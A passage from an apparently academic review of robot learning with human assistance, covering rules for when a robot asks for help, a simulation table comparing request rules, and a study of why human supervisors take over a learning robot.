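The rewards include no penalty for taking the person's time. The reward for progress after help is at least six times the reward for progress alone, even if the robot would have managed without help. This could teach a robot to ask too often, but in the user study described earlier, the robot asked less often and explored more ground than it did under the fixed rule. Participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between the two methods.

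Jiang and colleagues also tested in simulation whether the Q-values were needed in addition to the network's two predictions of progress, with and without an intervention. The table shows the area explored in square metres.

| Request rule | With expert help | With novice help |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the two predictions | 219 | 205 |
| Q-values, trained without the predictions | 220 | 199 |
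| Q-values, trained with the predictions | 232 | 217 |

The combination worked best. Q-values alone were no better than simple thresholds on the predictions, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning what the robot and the person can each achieve.

Neither the user study nor the simulations included an alarm based on the robot's uncertainty about its own actions. One competing method in the simulations used an uncertainty bonus, but it concerned the reward for alerting or continuing, not the robot's movements.

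### When people take over

Kelly and colleagues set their threshold from the moments when a driver chose to take control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined what prompts such decisions. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks, 24 runs in total. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its values to judge the robot's actions.

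People did not take over because of a single bad action. Compared with the best available action, the robot's choice was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The difference was in recent progress, the change in the state's value over the last *k* steps:

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

Takeovers followed periods in which the value had levelled off or fallen. If the value was 0.40 twenty steps ago and is 0.41 now, the robot has made almost no progress, even though no single action was clearly wrong and an ensemble might have agreed on all of them. A signal computed from the current state alone can miss this, but a program with a value network can detect it by comparing the current value with earlier ones.

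However, a stall may not be the best time to ask. Gokmen and colleagues report that people told to stop a robot before it fails tend to stop it too early or too late. A request rule that imitates human takeovers would have the same bad timing.

The participants' corrections were also worse than both the reference policy's actions and human demonstrations of the task. Imperfect help avoids less of the loss, which changes the result of the cost rule. If a person lowers the risk of a 100-point crash from 10% to 6% instead of 2%, the request avoids an expected loss of 4 points instead of 8, which is less than its cost of 5.
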